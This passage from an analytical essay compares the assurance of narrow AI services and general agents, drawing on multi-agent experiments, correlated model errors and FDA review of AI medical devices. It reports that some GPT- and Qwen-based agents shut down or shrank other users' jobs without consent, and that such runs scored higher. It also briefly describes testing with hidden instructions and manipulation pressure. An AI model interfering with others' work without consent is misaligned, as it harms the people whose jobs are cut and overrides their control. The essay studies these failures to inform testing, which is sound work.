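The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work. In the sepsis task, this brought every model's teams back to about the single agent's level. Naming a safety lead without the written requirements had uneven results, but still worked better than a group chat, which helped some models. Having coders review one another's modules did not close the gap in the sepsis task, even when reviewers were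 told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety.

A safety lead is easy to add, but it is one more thing to assess. It can inspect and alter everything, so it has a broad job and wide permissions, much like Ngo's overseer. If the building firm relies on one, the firm has to test whether the lead notices problems that span several services and whether it causes new problems by changing services that worked.

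The experiment is limited evidence about commercial services because its agents were building one program together, whereas a firm's services do complete jobs, and because all the models came from one developer. The single agent's balance between safety and cost is also only a reference point. But the experiment does show that the same model can balance the two very differently when its work is divided, so testing the model alone would have been misleading.

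### Separate agents for separate people

In *Aligning AI Teams*, all the agents shared the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people and draw on the same resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single coordinator for everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, with team agents that could message one another.

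| Shared resource | What the score measures | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code changes | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic calendar, all facts in one call | The same | 83% | 71% |

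In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also had different scenarios. A tester who tried only small teams would have missed most of this. Agents using GPT and Qwen models often shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a tester who checked only the group's total would have preferred them.

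The fixes worked, but they were specific to each setting. In the clinic setting, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent, though only the team had the new instructions. In the computing budget setting, designating a lead helped. In the meal and travel setting, letting only a lead check out did no better than rerunning the failed cases. A firm therefore has to test a standard fix on its own combination of services before relying on it.

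Such tests take a lot of compute. Running 74 of the scenarios once each with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens. Claiming a failure rate below 1 percent for each scenario requires 299 runs of it without a failure, which would use about a trillion tokens in total.

Testing the agents individually would not replace testing them together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment that put copies of one model into groups of nine, which shared resources and had eight jobs to complete. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, and in the other, each saw a different number. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, and the researchers changed only how they sorted them into groups. Gemini agents chose the resource labelled A almost equally often in both conditions,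 142 times out of 216 with a common number and 144 times with different ones. Yet only one of the 24 groups with a common number completed all eight jobs, compared with 13 of the 24 groups with different numbers. The groups' results differed because of which agents chose alike, rather than how often agents chose A overall.

### What testers can see between services

Defenders of narrow services can fairly reply that people can log and read what passes between services. Paliskara and colleagues did this with the personal assistants and found that the user's request had reached the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 percent of the runs that ended in an order. But the agent had the request in its context, the text the model works from, in only 47 to 67 percent of those runs, because agents often placed the order before reading all their messages.

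The researchers then added a software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. They reran the cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed, and the teams honoured the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent when rerun without the rule. If one model planning a meal for everyone had overlooked the same request, there would have been no message log and no obvious place to add such a rule. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into sentences are much harder to use than a log of messages and when agents read them.

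The value of this visibility depends on whether people preserve it. Dai asked why somebody could not build a general agent by connecting a service that writes plans to one that carries them out. A defender of the services model answered that each service would still be bounded, and that a person could check the plan before the second service acted on it. Dai replied that a developer in a hurry would remove the person and optimise the plans for machines to read. Logs are also of little help when every message is correct. In the example of the unpaid wages, each entry would show a service doing its job, and only somebody thinking about payday would see the danger.

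A second reply is that general agents also have this problem. Paliskara and colleagues note that coding tools now include teams of agents that share a task list and message one another. If the building firm gave each of its thirty office staff a general agent, those agents would compete for one calendar and one budget, even with no narrow services involved. *Worse Together* is therefore evidence for giving one agent the whole job, not for general agents as such.

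Even one agent consists of a model, tools, memory and ordinary software, and *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) found that failures in such systems rarely stay within one component. Hazards can also cause failures together that they don't cause separately. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes tests of 16 models, each working as a single agent, against hazards such as hidden instructions and faulty tools, first one at a time and then together. Of the failures in the combined tests, 19 percent had not occurred in any of the matching single-hazard tests, so testing each hazard separately would have missed them.

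The third view is therefore right that interactions need their own tests. But the total burden does not necessarily stay the same, because the firm can choose the links between its services but not the connections inside a general agent.

### Services that make the same mistakes

Using one service to check another helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses a fraction *p* of errors, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The share of errors that gets past both is

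*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each service misses 1 percent of errors and the misses are uncorrelated, 0.01 percent of errors get past both, as calculated earlier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between leading AI models from different companies when they judge which of two answers is better. At that level, about 0.43 percent of errors would get past both services, 43 times as many as with uncorrelated misses. Pairing a leading model with one of the open-weight judges gave a correlation of only 0.07, which would let about 0.08 percent through. A weaker model that fails on different cases can therefore be the more useful checker, as long as its own miss rate is not much higher.

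These correlations come from judging answers, and the figures for other tasks vary widely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on forecasting questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on its tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90.

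The firm would therefore have to measure the correlation on its own work, which takes more data than it might expect. If two readers each get 1 percent of invoices wrong, each will make about five errors on 500 old invoices, too few to show whether the errors coincide.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all the models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 percent. Voting among the models could not have produced a right answer to any of those 17 problems. Seventeen problems are, however, a small basis for estimating how often all the models fail together.

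Redundancy can still be worthwhile. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI. At least two of the 48 versions failed on 429 of the million inputs tested, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Yet voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Buying services from different vendors would not protect the building firm from an unclear rule it had given to all of them.

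Services that wrap the same base model have the least protection against shared blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives the example of a model that tends to miss a kind of flaw when writing code and also tends to miss it when defending or testing that code. A variety of base models can be hard to find, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 80 percent of the market, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026).

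Adding more services on the same model does not reduce the effect of a bad update. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this argument for groups of agents that share a model, and recommends removing agents' destructive permissions or limiting which agents have them. The building firm could, for example, let only one service start payments and have ordinary software check each account number against the list of suppliers, since a bad update to the base model would not affect that software.

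## What medical device regulation shows about both arrangements

The building firm sets its own standard of proof, but an American hospital that buys software to read scans relies partly on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has reviewed AI products one stated job at a time for years, and it now also receives products built on shared base models. Its files allow the closest real comparison of the two arrangements, although the products discussed here are all narrower than a general agent.

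FDA review starts from a product's intended use, the medical purpose for which its maker offers it. The indications for use name the conditions, the patients and the kind of scan. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. This route does not always require clinical testing, as Windecker, Baj and colleagues explain in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). A device with no equivalent on the market faces a stricter review.

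Reviewers can rely on a device's intended use much as a tester relies on a specification. If a company states that its software flags suspected appendicitis on CT scans of adults, it is clear which scans to test it on and what counts as a miss.

### One finding, then eleven

Aidoc makes software that examines CT scans and alerts doctors to urgent cases. In 2025 it sought FDA authorization for a product that looks only for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. According to the FDA's summary, Aidoc ran the software on 509 past cases from five US sites and compared its flags with the judgement of three senior radiologists.

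In January 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared an Aidoc product that looks for 11 findings in scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture. Aidoc fine-tuned the algorithm from a foundation (base) model and locked it so that it does not change in use. Eleven weeks later the FDA cleared a separate filing for four more findings, including collapsed lung and shoulder fracture.

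| | Aortic dissection, 2025 filing | Cleared January 2026 | Cleared March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Cases per finding | 509 | 280 | 280 |
| Cases summed over findings | 509 | 3,080 | 1,120 |
| Distinct scans | 509 | 1,769 | 772 |
| Share of true findings caught (sensitivity) | 92.7% | 94% to 99.3% | 94.8% to 97.8% |
| Share of clear scans left unflagged (specificity) | 92.8% | 95.7% to 99.3% | 95.9% to 99.3% |

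In both 2026 filings, the software had to reach 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity for every finding. It also had to score above 0.95 on the area under the curve, which is the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen scan with the finding above a randomly chosen scan without it. The software met all three requirements for all 15 findings.

Aidoc tested 11 findings on 280 cases each, for a total of 3,080 case readings, but needed only 1,769 scans because a scan that shows appendicitis can also serve as a negative case for pelvic fracture. This saved 43 percent of the scans it would otherwise have had to collect, though each finding still needed its own test. The March filing again used 280 cases for each new finding and again took the aortic dissection product as its predicate, so the 11 results from January did not reduce the testing.

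Eleven companies with separately trained models could have agreed to pool their scans and tested every model on the same 1,769, so the saving in scans did not require a shared model. Aidoc did save paperwork by filing once. The FDA estimates on its form that a response takes 79 hours on average, so 11 separate filings would take about 870 hours. A single filing for 11 findings probably takes longer than the average one, but hardly 11 times as long.

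According to Aidoc's January summary, the aortic dissection product also has an algorithm fine-tuned from a foundation model. The table therefore does not compare a purpose-built model with a shared one, and the drop from 509 cases to 280 per finding is not evidence that a broader model needs less testing.

The January results allow a rough check on how well performance on one finding carries over to another. The software missed 1 of 140 spleen injuries (0.7 percent) and 9 of 150 obstructing kidney stones (6 percent). Some of this gap may be chance, because these are the best and worst of 11 results. A tester who had tried only spleen injuries would have correctly expected stones to pass an 80 percent bar, but would have badly underestimated their miss rate. Carry-over was therefore good enough only for a loose claim, and even that may overstate it, since a company is unlikely to file for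 findings that did badly in development.

An 80 percent threshold is far looser than the 1 percent failure rate the building firm wanted. It is tolerable here because the software only brings a scan to a doctor's attention sooner. It never removes a scan from the radiologists' queue or moves one down, so a patient whose scan it misses waits no longer than they would have without it. False alarms do little harm for the same reason. Aidoc estimates that only about a quarter of the aortic product's flags are correct, which would be worrying in a device that started treatment.

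Testing each finding separately does not show how often a patient with none of the 11 conditions gets at least one flag, which a hospital would want to know. If the 11 checks made their mistakes independently, the published specificities imply that this would happen on about 24 percent of such scans. On the same assumption, 11 separate products, each with the aortic product's specificity of 92.8 percent, would together produce at least one false flag on about 56 percent. The real figures could be quite different, because the mistakes may coincide and not every scan shows the whole trunk, so somebody has to measure the combined rate directly under either arrangement.

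Aidoc's model is broad only within a fixed list. A doctor cannot type in a twelfth request, and the output is always a set of flags, each with a preview image. These clearances are therefore evidence about narrow services that share a base model. They support the claim that a fixed list makes a shared model possible to assess, but give little reason to think that sharing a model removes the need to test each use. They also cannot show how the FDA would test a system whose tasks were not listed in advance.

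### Narrow products with thin evidence

All three Aidoc summaries end by describing the products as tools for suspected "incidental pulmonary embolism pathologies". A pulmonary embolism is a clot in the lung, and none of the three products is designed to detect one. The phrase is presumably left over from an older filing, and it does no harm because the official indications are correct. But it was not corrected in any of the three reviews, even though the documents contained very few things to check.

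Many narrow devices reach the market with much less public evidence than Aidoc's. Windecker and colleagues examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024, 97 percent of which had come through the 510(k) route. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 56 percent of the devices, stated that there had been no such study for 24 percent, and gave no information either way for the other 20 percent. Only 12 of the 505 reported studies (2.4 percent) were randomised trials.

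The reported studies often lacked detail. About half did not state their design. Only 29 percent reported results by sex, and only 23 percent by age. Sensitivity figures were available for only 183 devices, or one in five of the full list. A hospital with an unusual patient population would often not have known whether a device suited its patients.

Companies had recalled 43 of the devices. The recall rate, calculated from the published totals, was 2.6 percent for devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8 percent for those reported to have had none, and 7.2 percent for those with no information either way. The difference does not prove that the missing studies would have caught the faults. Products that combine software with a physical device had a recall rate of 12 percent, against 2 percent for software alone, and may also be less likely to have had a study.

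The review covers only what the FDA published, and companies may have given the agency evidence that outsiders cannot see. Even so, its findings count against the assumption that narrow services will be well tested because they are easy to test. The 510(k) route lets many makers skip a clinical study, and many of them evidently do. The findings also lend some support to concentrating the work, on the grounds that hundreds of separate assessments will include many poor ones. However, the weakness comes largely from the legal standard, and a lenient standard would weaken the assessment of one general system just as much.

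### Examining a device like a doctor

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should review devices that generate text, images or other open-ended output. The agency stresses that its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do everything it describes.

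The paper begins with a problem familiar to supporters of the intractability argument. Reviewers of ordinary medical software rely on extensive tests of a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but for generative devices the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The FDA's worry is well founded, mainly because a maker has no real requests to sample before release and an expert has to judge each answer. The FDA slightly overstates the statistical problem of having many kinds of input, since a random sample of real requests can bound the average failure rate however many kinds there are.

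The FDA suggests assessing the competence of such devices, roughly as medical boards assess physicians. The fullest account of the proposal is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions. A device would first undergo automated tests on up to ten elements, chosen according to its intended use and risk. These elements include clinical knowledge, dose calculations, recognising an emergency and giving consistent answers when somebody rewords a question.

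One element covers whether the device stays within its scope. Testers would try to push it outside that scope with hidden instructions, emotional pressure or a long conversation that gradually changes the subject, and would also mark it down for refusing proper requests. *OffTopicEval* applied much the same two-sided test to single-purpose assistants. Another element, for agents, covers whether the device detects errors in its tools and stops for human approval before an irreversible step.

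The competence assessment that the FDA is considering for generative devices depends heavily on carry-over, because a sample of abilities would stand in for many untested uses. In the Aidoc clearances, one locked model performed the same kind of task on the same kind of scan, yet each finding was still tested on its own 280 cases. The FDA may have no better option for generative devices, but their tasks vary far more, so the proposal would rely most on carry-over where there is least evidence for it.

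The second stage, clinical confirmation, partly makes up for this. The paper describes five methods, from tests on past patient records to a prospective study, and does not call for a prospective study of every device. Shadow deployment is particularly useful for an open-ended device. The device runs on live cases while the hospital records its answers and hides them from the staff treating the patient. This gives makers the sample of real requests they lacked before release, without exposing patients to the answers. The main burden is the time clinicians spend marking those answers.

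Marking a device's answers also requires a standard. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the paper's suggestion of comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Either comparison avoids having to define a perfect answer, but it does not always make testing cheaper. Suppose doctors make a serious error in 5 percent of cases, and the maker wants to show that its device is at most 1 percentage point worse. If the two are equally good, a study with separate cases for each would need about 5,900 cases per side to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the device is within that margin. If regulators accepted a device up to 5 points worse, about 235 per side would be enough. The margin therefore affects the cost of testing more than the decision to compare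 the device with a doctor does.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the new vocabulary adds much, since benchmarks and clinical confirmation closely resemble the verification and validation that device makers already do. Her more serious complaint is that the paper does not explain how a maker should write the design requirements that are supposed to determine the pass marks, which is again the problem of the missing specification. The pass mark in an examination for doctors can be based on the profession's agreed duties, but a generative device may have no settled set of tasks on which to base one.

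The paper also proposes setting the amount of evidence by risk, measured by how independently a function acts, from offering general information to acting without supervision, and how bad it would be to rely on a wrong answer. In the paper's examples, advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department ranks high. A single chatbot could give both, so its maker would have to assess it at the level of its riskiest intended use or block that use. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the paper does not state how much testing each level of risk would require.

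### Trading tests before release for monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if a maker monitors the device closely afterwards. The consultancy Innolitics lists three ways to monitor: repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watching for gradual changes in performance. It strongly favours accepting more uncertainty in return for this monitoring, arguing that a study before release measures one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything.

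Both points are fair, but the exchange suits some devices much better than others. A radiologist reads every scan that Aidoc's software examines, so the hospital soon discovers a missed fracture and can log it with little extra work. When a chatbot tells a patient at home that chest pain is nothing to worry about, no one may ever connect the advice with what happened next. Monitoring would be weakest for the devices whose makers have the most to gain from testing less before release. Innolitics also gets its revenue from companies that would benefit from the change.

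Lenz adds that the agency has allowed for a similar exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Regulators may have good reason for their reluctance, since withdrawing a device that hospitals already depend on is harder than refusing to clear it.

Repeating a test is cheap when the right answers are already recorded. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a fixed test every night to detect whether a cloud provider had changed the underlying model without telling them. Aidoc could do this with its labelled scans for little more than the cost of computing. A maker of open-ended devices would need someone to mark new answers after every run or would have to trust an AI judge. The discussion paper appears to allow AI judges, provided they are as independent of the device maker and the model developer as human judges must be.

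### One file on the model, many devices

The paper's proposal for shared files on base models is the part most favourable to concentrating the work. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer would give the FDA a file of confidential information about its model, and any device maker with the developer's permission could cite that file in its own submission. Innolitics reports that the file might include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients and a promise to announce updates. The developer could then explain its model once, rather than separately for each device maker that builds on it.

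The file would reduce the explanation required but leave most of the testing in place. The FDA would evaluate the finished device as people will use it, and would not clear a model on its own. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show independently that its device is safe and effective. Europe similarly separates duties on models from duties on uses, but the American scheme would be voluntary.

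That exception could defeat the purpose. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose such information, and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A developer whose main business is office software may not care whether a small medical company finds its model easier to clear. Without a file, the device maker has to infer the model's weaknesses from outside. It might also learn of an update only when its device starts behaving differently, unless its contract requires notice.

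Responses to the paper show that these questions are unsettled. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments with widely varied advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That argument favours moving the work away from individual hospitals. But the company that sells a device often did not train its model, and may know little more about the model than the hospital does.

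The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on 19 October, supports the two risk scales with some refinements. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, also wants the rules to reflect the experience of providers who use these tools in complicated clinical work. A developer can't reproduce all of that work in its own tests, so hospitals would probably keep part of the burden whichever company was legally responsible.

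A settled policy may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, but the main guidance followed several years later, and individual clearances set the precedents in the meantime. For now those precedents favour narrow services. In December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, a device that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics, the model talks to the patient, but a fixed protocol determines the treatment.

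General agents fit this system as badly as they fit the EU's AI Act. In slides on generative devices, the FDA acknowledges that open-ended inputs and outputs make it hard to define the scope of a product's intended use. The August paper raises the question of whether agents need additional evaluation, but it proposes no separate framework for them and does not settle which functions count as medical devices. If one of the building firm's staff had chest pain and asked the office agent what to do, the answer could matter as much as anything Aidoc's filings cover. The FDA would probably never have reviewed the agent for that question, because its developer sells it for office work.
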